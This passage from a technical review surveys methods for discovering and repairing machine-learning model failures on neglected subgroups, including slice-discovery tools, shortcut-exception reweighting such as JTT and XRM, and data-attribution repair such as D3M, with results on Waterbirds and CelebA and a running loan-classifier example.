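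Students also disagreed about what they saw. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Everyone saw broccoli on pizza in one PlaneSpot slice, but they described another PlaneSpot slice in three different ways. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could treat the differing descriptions as candidates to test.

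The study was small, and radiologists or loan officers might interpret slices from their own field better than students interpret holiday photographs. The check on each hypothesis was also approximate, because it used images selected with CLIP, which tends to favour clear views of an object. For example, the model recognised 88% of the broccoli in the CLIP sample but only 58% of all the broccoli in the test images. The researchers therefore drew the comparison sample with CLIP too, and their conclusions held under two other methods of comparison.

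*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) generates images that strongly activate a classifier and uses a language model to describe the classifier's biases from those images. The paper includes a later and larger user study, in which 100 participants compared the generated images with heatmaps of the regions that a classifier relied on. The participants did not propose groups with high error rates, so the study can't show whether people identify such groups correctly.

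### Descriptions first, errors second

A developer can write the descriptions first and then measure the error rate on the examples that match each one, instead of naming clusters. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) does this for photographs by creating attributes that serve as the columns of a table. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as colour, clutter and sharpness. It bases these on comparisons between pairs of images from the dataset and on what could make two classes hard to tell apart. It then lists possible values for each attribute and assigns one to every image.

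The result is a table, which HiBug2 searches much like SliceLine, dropping any combination of attributes that covers fewer than ten images. For combinations of four attributes, this was about 510 times as fast as brute force. HiBug2 calls a combination an error slice if the model's performance on it is at least 0.2 below its overall performance. On photographs of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 error slices for ResNet18, a small network, and 499 for CLIP. One of ResNet18's slices was white teddy bears holding nothing, which the network confused with polar bears.

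HiBug2 calculates each slice's error rate from every image with the same tags, so it avoids the selection problem that misled Johnson and colleagues' students. However, small slices can look bad by chance. If a model is right on 78% of images, a slice of ten on which it does no worse than usual still has about a 5% chance of scoring at least 20 points below that level. For one model that locates people's limbs, HiBug2 listed 11,357 slices. That is too many to read, and ranking them from worst to best will tend to put small slices that did badly by chance at the top. Wrong tags are another risk, although Chen and colleagues argue that a few of them rarely change a slice's average.

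Descriptions can also be used to guess at failures that don't appear in the data. HiBug2 takes a known error slice and replaces one tag with a similar one, or prompts the GPT model to suggest new combinations. Image classification was 7.6% worse than overall on slices predicted by replacing tags, and 18.4% worse on those suggested by the GPT model.

A list of tags cannot easily express how objects relate to each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, have a language model write whole conditions instead, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". Some come from its general knowledge of what makes the task hard, and others from captions of the actual images. A vision-language model then judges whether each object meets the condition, and its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no" give a degree of match:

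c = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

Raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a match of 0.88. GH-ESD sorts the objects with a match above 0.5 and checks whether errors become more common as the match increases. It fits a line to the errors in each of many overlapping stretches of this ranking, and keeps the condition if the steepest line is steep enough. Choosing the steepest of many lines makes it easier for a condition to pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation.

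The GH-ESD paper tests the method on its own benchmark of more than 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 42 kinds of failure in object detection and segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. GH-ESD's precision-at-10 on the detection tasks was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. But the benchmark replaces the models' predictions with correct answers everywhere outside those 42 kinds of failure, which removes the scattered errors that would make the failures harder to find in practice.

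### Naming differences between language models

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) applies the idea to text, but it finds groups first and names them afterwards. It looks for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It represents each word in a collection as a list of 770 numbers, of which 768 describe the word in its context and two are the probabilities that the models gave it. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each list from a small number of components, then learns 3,000 candidate features. For each feature, the method collects the words that activate it most strongly, up to 50.

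A feature is kept if the median gap between the two models' probabilities is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a description of each remaining feature and checks it against the examples, and the researchers correct or discard the descriptions that don't fit.

On about 80 million words, the method found that larger models were better at archaic spelling and vernacular, while models trained for chat did well on certain features of dialogue. It also found differences between models with almost the same average score. Some groups were very narrow, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were". Such detail would be hard to get from a list of categories written in advance. But the probabilities help to form the groups, and Claude checks each description only against examples from the group. As with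 Johnson and colleagues' slices, a description can fit all the examples even if the gap between the models disappears in other text that matches it. A fairer test would compare the models on new sentences containing "if you were".

### Concepts inside the model

A description can fit the failures without identifying their cause. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to find the cause in the model itself. They use a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A person can change a concept by hand and see how the predicted class changes.

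CB-SLICE starts with the examples that the model gets wrong. For each concept *i*, it calculates how much the answer would change if the concept were definitely absent or definitely present:

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) · D(answer with i absent ‖ answer) + cᵢ · D(answer with i present ‖ answer)

Here cᵢ is the model's probability that the concept is present, and D measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. CB-SLICE keeps the most influential concepts for each class and clusters the errors by their scores on those concepts. The clustering favours groups whose members share both true and predicted concepts. CB-SLICE names each cluster after the concepts that, if changed, would do most to move its members to another cluster.

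On Waterbirds, it found a group of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds. The model had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. A watery background alone is an unlikely explanation, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In other slices, the model predicted every named concept correctly but the combination was rare, so collecting more examples of that combination may help.

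Konforti and colleagues compared precision-at-10 on four datasets with known failures. MetaShift contains cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and MNIST-Sum contains pairs of handwritten digits to add up. These are the results for one way of training the concept model:

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
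| MNIST-Sum | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE's lead on MetaShift is about as large as the variation between runs, but its other leads are substantial. However, it had a considerable advantage because its concept model needs annotated concepts for training, and in all four datasets these included the properties that define the known failures, such as the background in Waterbirds. A lender with equally good annotations could simply filter by them. CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, so calculating an error rate requires counting the correct answers among similar examples, as Konforti and colleagues did for the landbirds on water.

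### Guessed attributes in medical images

The usual remedy for scarce group labels is to predict them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images with a method called CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as age band, sex, camera and image quality from the image itself. CAPRA uses a small set of images with true records to adjust its confidence, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. An auditor can then compare the diagnostic model's performance on, say, good and poor quality images, even where nobody recorded the quality.

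CAPRA can also guide retraining. Each attribute's weight is proportional to how reliably CAPRA predicts it, multiplied by the gap in the diagnostic model's performance across the attribute's values.

The researchers added CAPRA to five existing retraining methods and tested them on retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, though some gains were small. With Group DRO, it rose from 51.5% to 69.9% on the retinal images, but Group DRO had to use guessed groups and was poorly suited to the setting. Average accuracy across the diagnostic classes fell in four comparisons. The largest drop was in one chest X-ray comparison, where average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 81.0% and worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%.

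CAPRA needs some true records, and it can show gaps only on attributes that somebody has chosen in advance.

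## Examples that contradict a shortcut

Another family of methods relies on how a model learns, so it needs no attribute chosen in advance. A *shortcut* is a feature that goes with the right answer in most of the training data without being the reason for it. A model tends to learn an easy shortcut first, and the neglected subset is the examples where that shortcut points to the wrong answer. These examples don't have to lie close together or fit a short rule.

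Suppose the lender trained its classifier on older loans, from years when a factory closure had pushed most borrowers in district 7 into default. The classifier can then use living there as a shortcut for predicting default, and the neglected subset is the residents who repaid. The lender might find these people without suspecting the district, by checking which applicants a half-trained classifier gets wrong.

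### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set up the two tasks on which researchers test most of these methods. For Waterbirds, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and oceans. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to say whether somebody is blond, and the shortcut is the person's sex. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of each group:

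| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

A rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of the Waterbirds training images and wrong for the other 240. In CelebA, about 98% of the men are not blond, so being a man strongly predicts not being blond. Being a woman doesn't predict being blond, because only 24% of the women are. The clear exceptions are therefore the blond men, who make up less than 1% of the training data.

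### Train briefly and collect the mistakes

Training errors reveal the examples that contradict a shortcut only early in training, as Sagawa and colleagues' results show. After one pass over the Waterbirds training data, an ordinary model was right on 86.2% of the training images but only 7.1% of those in the worst group. After 300 passes it was right on all the training images, yet its test accuracy in the worst group was only 60.0%. It had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning to ignore the background. On CelebA, training accuracy in the worst group rose from 14.2% after one pass to 99.9% after 50, but test accuracy there was only 41.1%.

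*Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), relies on this window. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of passes, T, and lists the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model, counting each listed example λ times:

λ · (sum of losses on the list) + (sum of losses on everything else)

If the lender's half-trained classifier made the 85 mistakes in the loan example and λ were 10, group B's share of the total weight would rise from 10% to 26%. But each of the 45 misclassified members of A would gain as much weight as each of the 40 in B.

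On Waterbirds, JTT's list included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). They made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that about half of the list was waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. The researchers suggest that the model misses these because waterbirds of any kind are only 23% of the data. When they removed these birds from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. On CelebA, roughly three-quarters of the list was blond women. JTT therefore works partly by correcting for a rare label, as ARL did on the Adult data, as well as by finding exceptions to a shortcut.

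JTT chooses its high-loss examples once and keeps the list, whereas worst-fraction training chooses them again at every step. This difference seems to matter. When Liu and colleagues refreshed JTT's list every ten passes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they refreshed it every 50. At some points in worst-fraction training, the high-loss set contained as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

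### Other ways to isolate the exceptions

*Learning from Failure* (LfF), a 2020 method, trains two models side by side and makes the first one lean on the shortcut deliberately. If the first model gives probability *p* to the right answer, its loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the log loss, this multiplies an example's influence by p^q. With *q* at 0.7, an example already predicted with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence, while one with *p* = 0.1 keeps 20%. Whatever the model learns first, it goes on learning. The second model weights each example by

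loss of first model / (loss of first model + loss of second model)

If the first model gives the correct label for a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5, the example has a weight of 0.77. LfF assumes that the first model becomes confident early on examples that fit the shortcut. If the exceptions were just as easy to learn, the first model's training would favour them too.

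*Environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL) also starts with a briefly trained model. It then searches for a way to split the training data into two parts, called *environments*, so that the errors in the model's scores differ as much as possible between them. If the model relies on the background, for example, it would do better with more extreme scores on images where the background matches the bird, and with weaker or reversed scores on the others. EIIL then trains a new model to work well in both environments. The method assumes that the first model has learned the shortcut and little else. If that model had learned to recognize the birds themselves, the split would follow some other kind of error.

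*Cross-risk minimisation* (XRM) tries to avoid having to stop at the right moment. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, train two classifiers, each on a random half of the data, and let each one predict the half it has not seen. A classifier can't have memorised those examples, so a mistake there suggests that the example breaks the general pattern. When a classifier makes a confident mistake on an unseen example, XRM changes that example's training label to the mistaken answer with probability

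(p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1)

where *p* is the classifier's confidence in its answer and *K* is the number of possible answers. With two answers, a confidence of 0.9 gives an 80% chance of a change, and a confidence of 0.55 gives 10%. If one classifier calls a waterbird on land a landbird, the other will probably learn that it is one. Both classifiers therefore come to rely more and more on the background. In the end, XRM puts every example that either classifier gets wrong in one environment and the rest in another. Combining these with the true answers gives four groups, which take the place of recorded groups in Group DRO.

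XRM does not need a stopping time, but it still assumes that models learn the misleading feature fastest. Wrong labels are also a problem. Pezeshki and colleagues mention another method that treats a confident mistake on unseen data as a sign of a wrong label. XRM would put the clerk's 20 mislabelled loans in the same environment as the neglected applicants, because the loans would look like exceptions to a shortcut.

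### The first results

These are the published test results for the three older methods. The figures for EIIL come from Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison, and the others from Liu and colleagues. Only Group DRO used group labels in the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
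| LfF | 91.2% | 78.0% | 85.1% | 77.2% |
| EIIL | 96.9% | 78.7% | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| JTT | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

On these two datasets and two text datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO. This made it seem that developers could do without most group labels.

### The labels in the validation data

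All of these methods, including ordinary training, used group labels in the validation data. JTT needs a value for T, a value for λ and the usual training settings, and Liu and colleagues chose the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. They also tested what happens without those labels, when the developer chooses the settings with the best average accuracy instead. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test data, again with Pezeshki and colleagues' figures for EIIL:

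| Method | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, no labels | CelebA, labels | CelebA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-fraction training | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 64.5% | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without the labels, JTT does about as well as the ordinary models that Sagawa and colleagues trained to the end (60.0% and 41.1%). Pezeshki and colleagues report somewhat higher figures for JTT without labels (71.2% and 48.3%), but the drop is still large. The drop occurs because choosing models by average accuracy favours those that use the shortcut. Liu and colleagues found that this way of choosing led to longer training and weaker limits on complexity, conditions under which models memorise the exceptions.

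JTT needs few labels. With 119 labelled validation images, it still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, though with half as many it fell to 76.0%. The main difficulty is that somebody must already know that the background is the shortcut in order to label it, and a developer who knew that would have less need for a search.

### Choosing a model without them

XRM chooses its settings by picking the pair of classifiers that ends with the most changed labels, on the reasoning that each change is evidence of reliance on a shortcut. It can also sort the validation data into environments, so the developer can tune Group DRO on the inferred groups. With no group labels, worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. In the same experiments, Group DRO with the true group labels reached 86.5% and 88.3%, and ordinary training without group labels reached 66.4% and 54.3%. XRM's average accuracy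 was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. The Waterbirds average is not comparable with those in the first results table, probably because those weight the groups by their shares of the training data.

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, use a simple classifier's predictions in place of the missing group labels. They fit a linear classifier on top of a network pretrained on images, usually without the answers. Such a classifier can't memorise much, so they expect it to rely on the shortcut. They then group the validation images by true answer and by the linear classifier's prediction. A waterbird that it classifies as a landbird probably has land behind it. The developer keeps the model with the highest accuracy in the worst of these inferred groups.

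The linear classifier also helps to train the final model, in a method their paper calls uLA. Suppose that 95% of the images it classifies as landbirds are landbirds. During training, uLA starts each of these images at odds of 19 to 1 in favor of landbird, so the final model gains little by learning the background again and has to learn what the background doesn't explain. The developer removes these starting odds when the model is in use. Worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, although the CelebA figure varied by 3.7 points between runs.

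CelebA is the better test of these two replies. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set so that half of its images contradict the shortcut, compared with 5% of the training images. A developer who hadn't discovered the shortcut couldn't do this, and exceptions would be as rare in the validation set as in training. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would then be harder and noisier. In CelebA, blond men are as rare in the validation data as in the training data, and both methods still work.

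Inferred labels can also fail completely. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested model selection on the Follicles dataset. With true labels for the shortcut, the link between validation and test scores was fragile, but the model with the best validation score was also best on the test data. With labels inferred by the SpRAy method, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random. SpRAy may have found a different shortcut from the one that mattered in the test.

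### The figures in 2026

Much of the field still uses validation labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses them to choose the final version of every method it compares, including those designed to work without them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, sort published results by the labels each method used, which makes the comparison fairer. The best worst-group accuracy in each category is:

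| Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| None (XRM with Group DRO) | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Validation data, to choose settings | 90.4% | 88.8% |
| Validation data, to choose settings and fit the model | 93.1% | 89.8% |
| Training data | 91.4% | 88.9% |

The figures come from different papers with different procedures, so small gaps mean little, especially on CelebA. The worst group there has 180 test images, so each image changes accuracy by 0.56 points, and the four figures between 88.8% and 89.8% differ by less than two images. XRM's results have held up well by this measure, and true labels no longer show a visible advantage on CelebA.

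The 93.1% is the score of ProME itself, which divides the training data according to how much closer each example is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. It then refits the network's last layer on validation data with true group labels. Four variants of the first step differed by 12.2 points in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds before the refit, but only by 1.25 points after it. The final score therefore depended mostly on the labelled validation data and very little on how the exceptions were found.

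*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs no search. Developers usually penalise a linear classifier for large coefficients. A feature that varies widely needs only a small coefficient to change the answer, so the penalty favours it. If one feature varies ten times as much as another, the same effect on the answer incurs a hundredth of the penalty. *Whitening* rescales the features and removes the correlations between them, so that all directions vary equally. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over the same classifier without it, and it also helped on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a shortcut to "contradiction". Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be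 a simple feature in their sense, and that a model may need it for the task.

### When the easy feature is the right one

All these methods assume that the easily learned feature is the misleading one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this assumption using handwritten digits in two colours. In the training data, colour agrees with the right answer 85% of the time and shape 75%, and colour is easier to learn. When the test makes colour misleading and keeps shape reliable, XRM with Group DRO scores 71%, against 37% for ordinary training. When shape is misleading and colour stays reliable, XRM scores 57%, against 85% for ordinary training.

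The pooled training data look the same in both versions, so a developer cannot choose a method from them alone. A general proof establishes that some outside knowledge is necessary. The lender likewise needs to know whether district 7 is still related to repayment. If the factory closure has lasting effects, a method that suppresses the district will remove a feature that partly explains who defaults.

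### Groups neglected for other reasons

A model can also do badly on a group because it has too little training data for it. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the extreme case by training models to recognise the shape of coloured objects in photographs, with half of the combinations of shape and colour missing from the training data. Average accuracy across all combinations was 47.7% for ordinary training, 48.9% for JTT and 46.0% for Group DRO. Reweighting can't increase the influence of examples that aren't in the training data. uLA reached 80.5%, but further tests indicated that the improvement came from pretraining, not from its way of dealing with shortcuts.

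Having few examples of a group is a problem even when the group is present and labelled. In the ProME experiments, Wang and colleagues kept the network fixed and refitted its last layer with equal weight on each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% when they refitted on the training data, which has 56 waterbirds on land, and 92.5% when they used the validation data, which has 133. On CelebA, where even the smallest training group has 1,387 members, the two figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. Group size may not be the whole explanation. The network had already fitted the training images, so refitting the last layer on them may have helped less.

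Group B's problem might instead be that steady wages predict repayment in A but not in B, as in the earlier example. People with irregular incomes who repaid would look like exceptions to a shortcut, and JTT would raise their weight in both groups. The classifier would rely less on income for everybody, which might help B but would discard a sound reason for decisions in A.

### From birds to people

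Waterbirds shows that these methods can work when there is one strong shortcut that models learn early and that has no real connection to the answer. The researchers guaranteed that lack of connection by pasting the birds onto the backgrounds, but nobody can guarantee it for a person's district, income or schooling, which may be partly a reason for the outcome and partly a proxy for ethnicity.

The worst group in CelebA is blond men, who are difficult because they are rare among blond celebrities. A different task on the same photographs is a little closer to a fairness problem. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) trained models to tell old faces from young ones, using training data in which old men and young women are over-represented. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7% with ordinary training, 61.0% with JTT and 74.8% with Group DRO. JTT thus achieved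 less than a quarter of the gain that Group DRO achieved with true group labels, although JTT had group labels for validation. In the same experiments, JTT reached only 63.6% on Waterbirds, far below the 86.7% originally reported, so its success there also depends on how the developer trains and tunes it.

In CivilComments, the groups are comments that mention particular religions, races or sexual orientations. JTT raised worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 57.4% to 69.3%, close to Group DRO's 69.9%. But Liu and colleagues note that giving toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight, with no search for exceptions, does about as well as Group DRO. JTT's gain is therefore weak evidence that finding exceptions to a shortcut helps.

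## Training examples that cause the errors, and how the data are repaired

A classifier's errors often harm people other than those whose records caused them. In the lender's case, the old defaults from the factory closure lead the classifier to turn away residents of district 7 who would now repay. The classifier may predict all of those defaults correctly, so a search for misclassified or high-loss examples could miss them.

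JTT and similar methods give the exceptions more weight. A developer who can identify the records that cause the errors can remove them instead. If the data are insufficient rather than misleading, the developer has to add examples or features, or use a different kind of model.

### Data attribution

*Data attribution* estimates how the model's output on one example would change if the developer removed a given training example and trained again. The score of training example *i* for a test example *z* is

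τᵢ(z) = f(z, trained on everything) − f(z, trained on everything except i)

In D3M, the main method of this kind for neglected groups, the output f is log(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. A training example with a positive score helps the model on *z*, and one with a negative score hurts it.

Suppose an applicant from district 7 will repay, and the classifier gives that outcome a probability of 0.45. If one old defaulted loan were removed from the training data, the probability would be 0.46. The classifier's output, measured in log-odds, is −0.20 with the loan and −0.16 without it, so the loan has a score of −0.04. If ten old loans have this score and their effects add up, removing all ten raises the output to 0.20 and the probability to 0.55, which turns a refusal into an approval. Effects don't always add up, since removing one of 300 similar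 loans leaves 299 that affect the classifier in the same way, but earlier research has found that sums of this kind can predict a network's outputs well.

Exact scores would require a separate training run for each training example. TRAK, a 2023 method, approximates the scores. It describes each example by its *gradient*, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the output for that example. It shortens these lists at random and uses them as the features of a linear model. A formula then gives the effect of leaving out one example from the linear model. D3M averages the results over 100 trained models, which takes a lot of computing but far less than one run for each of 50,000 photographs.

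### D3M: score, remove, retrain

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), begin with validation data that have group labels. They compute the attribution scores for every validation example and average them within each group, which shows how much each training example helps or hurts that group. They then combine the group averages into one score per training example:

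Aᵢ = Σ_g e^(ℓ_g) · τᵢ(g) / Σ_g e^(ℓ_g)

Here ℓ_g is the model's loss on group *g*, and τᵢ(g) is the average score of training example *i* for that group. Groups with higher losses get more weight, regardless of size. If the lender's loss were 0.2 in group A and 1.0 in group B, A would have 31% of the weight and B 69%. An old loan that helps A by 0.01 and hurts B by 0.02 would score −0.011. One that helps A by 0.03 and hurts B by 0.01 would score +0.002, because the help to A outweighs the harm to B even after weighting.

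D3M removes every training example with a negative score and trains a new model on the rest. Jain and colleagues found that this rule removes slightly too many examples. The developer can instead search for the number of removals that gives the best worst-group accuracy on the validation data.

### Groups from the attribution scores

The lender has no group labels for its validation data either. A variant for this case, AUTO-D3M, uses yet another definition of a group, which is a set of examples whose predictions depend on different training examples than other predictions do. Predictions for repayers in district 7 would depend heavily on old loans from the district, while predictions for other repayers would depend on loans from elsewhere.

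AUTO-D3M handles each class separately. It lists each validation example's attribution scores, one for every training example, and finds the direction in which these lists vary most (the first *principal component*). It then splits the class in two along that direction, placing the cut so that the lower-performing group contains 35% of the class. D3M then runs as before, using these pseudo-groups instead of recorded groups.

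The 35% is a crude setting. In CelebA's standard validation data, only 6% of blond people are men, so more than four-fifths of a pseudo-group of that size must be women. The repair still works fairly well there, as these worst-group accuracies show:

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA, age | CelebA, blond hair | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | None | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
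| AUTO-D3M | None | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Balancing by removal | Training and validation | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8% | 90.6% | 72.5% | 77.7% |

The MultiNLI result for AUTO-D3M isn't really label-free, because the researchers inspected the components and chose one that captured negation, which required already knowing the shortcut. The 72.5% given for Group DRO on Waterbirds is also far below the 91.4% reported elsewhere, so part of D3M's apparent success against fully labelled methods comes from a weak baseline.

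In the age task, choosing which photographs to remove worked better than removing them at random, and required fewer removals. The training set has about 40,000 photographs of old men and young women, who fit the shortcut, and about 10,000 of young men and old women. Balancing the groups means discarding 30,000 photographs at random from the larger groups. D3M, with labelled validation data, removed about 12,500, which is 2.4 times fewer, and reached a higher worst-group accuracy. Removing only the 10,000 most harmful photographs was enough to outperform balancing.

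Jain and colleagues also tried AUTO-D3M on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs with no recorded groups. For several classes, the first component separated images by colour or by what else was in the picture, such as whether a person appeared with a tench (a fish). People then sorted the test images into groups by hand to score the repair. Accuracy rose from 22.6% to 39.3% on red wolves with red coats, and from 35.6% to 50.5% on strawberries that were not on a plate. When people also sorted the validation images by hand, accuracy on the red-coated wolves reached 52.4%. Each class has only 50 test images, and each group has fewer, so these figures are rough.

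### Deleting rare but correct cases

The old defaults in district 7 did happen. Removing them will make the classifier work better for current residents, but will leave it with less evidence of what happens to borrowers when a large employer closes. The scores measure harm to the validation groups, so a true record can score as harmful as a false one.

On the age task, the most harmful categories included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows. Jain and colleagues looked at samples from these categories and found many labelling errors. Their example is platinum blond hair tagged as grey, which is an error in the hair tag, not the age label. The model never trained on hair tags, so a young woman with platinum hair and the label "young" is a rare but correctly labelled example.

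In another experiment, they deleted the five most harmful categories without trying to separate errors from correct cases. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%, a gain more than half as large as D3M's. The retrained model had seen no young people tagged with grey hair. The published results are for groups defined by age and sex, so they don't show how well the model does on such people.

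A developer can use attribution without deleting anything. *IFFair* (2025) reweights training examples by their estimated influence on each group, but it needs a recorded sensitive attribute. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) audits one decision at a time by changing a few training labels and checking whether the decision changes. This can expose a refusal that depends on possibly biased labels. A lender might find a list of the records behind a refusal more useful than automatic deletion, because a loan officer could recognise the factory closure in it.

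### Bias, variance and noise

Deletion makes sense when records mislead. It does nothing for a group on which the data contain too little information, and there the right repair depends on what is missing. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into three parts:

error in group a = noise + bias + variance

The definitions assume that the lender draws many training sets from the same population and trains a classifier on each. *Noise* is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the recorded features. If 80% of people with a given record repay, even the best prediction is wrong for the other 20%. *Bias* is the error from cases where the classifiers' majority vote differs from the best prediction. *Variance* measures how often a single classifier differs from that majority vote. A group's error is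 the sum of these three parts, though for error rates the sum needs correction factors because two mistakes can cancel out. The gap between two groups is then the sum of the differences in the three parts.

Reducing bias requires a different model. If steady wages predict repayment only in A, a single rule will fit A better than B, however many loans the lender adds. A decision tree could apply a separate rule in district 7, which would help the members of B who live there. Developers often penalise complexity to stop models from memorising the data, but this can increase the bias in one of the groups.

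Variance calls for more data. Chen and colleagues model the error in a group as a curve in its number of training examples, *n*:

error = α · n^(−β) + δ

A developer can estimate the curve by training on smaller samples. Suppose the error rate in district 7 is 37% with 100 training loans from the district and 29% with 400, and that β is 0.5. Then α is 1.6 and δ is 0.21. With 1,600 loans, the error rate would be about 25%, and no number of loans would bring it below 21%. The estimate of δ is often poor because the first term dominates at the sample sizes people have.

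When noise causes the errors, the remedy is to collect new features. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can close the gap in expected error unless it has more information or gives up some attainable accuracy, as levelling down does. To decide which features to collect, they suggest clustering the cases and looking for clusters with a large gap between groups. They used topic modelling, which sorts texts by the words they contain, to find such clusters. In their study of deaths in intensive care, accuracy for cancer patients differed by as much as 20% between protected groups. A hospital could then look for relevant information that it does not record about those patients.

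Without group labels, the lender can't apply the split to A and B, but it can do so for a subset it has found, such as district 7. Variance is the easiest part to estimate, by retraining on resampled data. Noise and bias are hard to tell apart when there are many features. The method also assumes that the recorded outcomes are right and that the training data come from the population the model will serve. Loans from the closure years don't meet the second condition, so collecting more of them would reinforce the classifier's error.

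### Choosing which examples to label next

Collecting more data at random brings in few members of a small group. *Active learning* instead has people label the examples the current model is least certain about, on the theory that these will often come from groups that are rare in its training data. But a neural network can make confident predictions about people unlike any in its training data, because it tends to discard features that don't help predict its training labels.

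In *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play*, Liu, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) use *introspective self-play* (ISP), which gives the network a second task of predicting whether an example belongs to an underrepresented group. To do that, the network must keep the features that distinguish such examples, and its uncertainty about them becomes more reliable.

Without group labels, ISP first has to guess which examples are underrepresented. It trains several networks on different parts of the data and compares, for each example, the networks that trained on it with those that didn't:

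bᵢ = average |prediction of networks that saw i − prediction of a network that did not|

If the first kind of network gives a repaid loan a 0.8 probability of repayment and the second gives it 0.3, the gap is 0.5. The loan follows a pattern that a network can learn only from that loan or others like it. If a clerk has recorded the wrong outcome for a loan, both kinds should give that outcome a low probability, perhaps 0.2 and 0.1, so the gap is only 0.1. The gap stays this small only if training stops before the networks memorise wrong labels. A list of the networks' mistakes on their own training data, as in JTT, would include the clerk's error and leave out the first loan.

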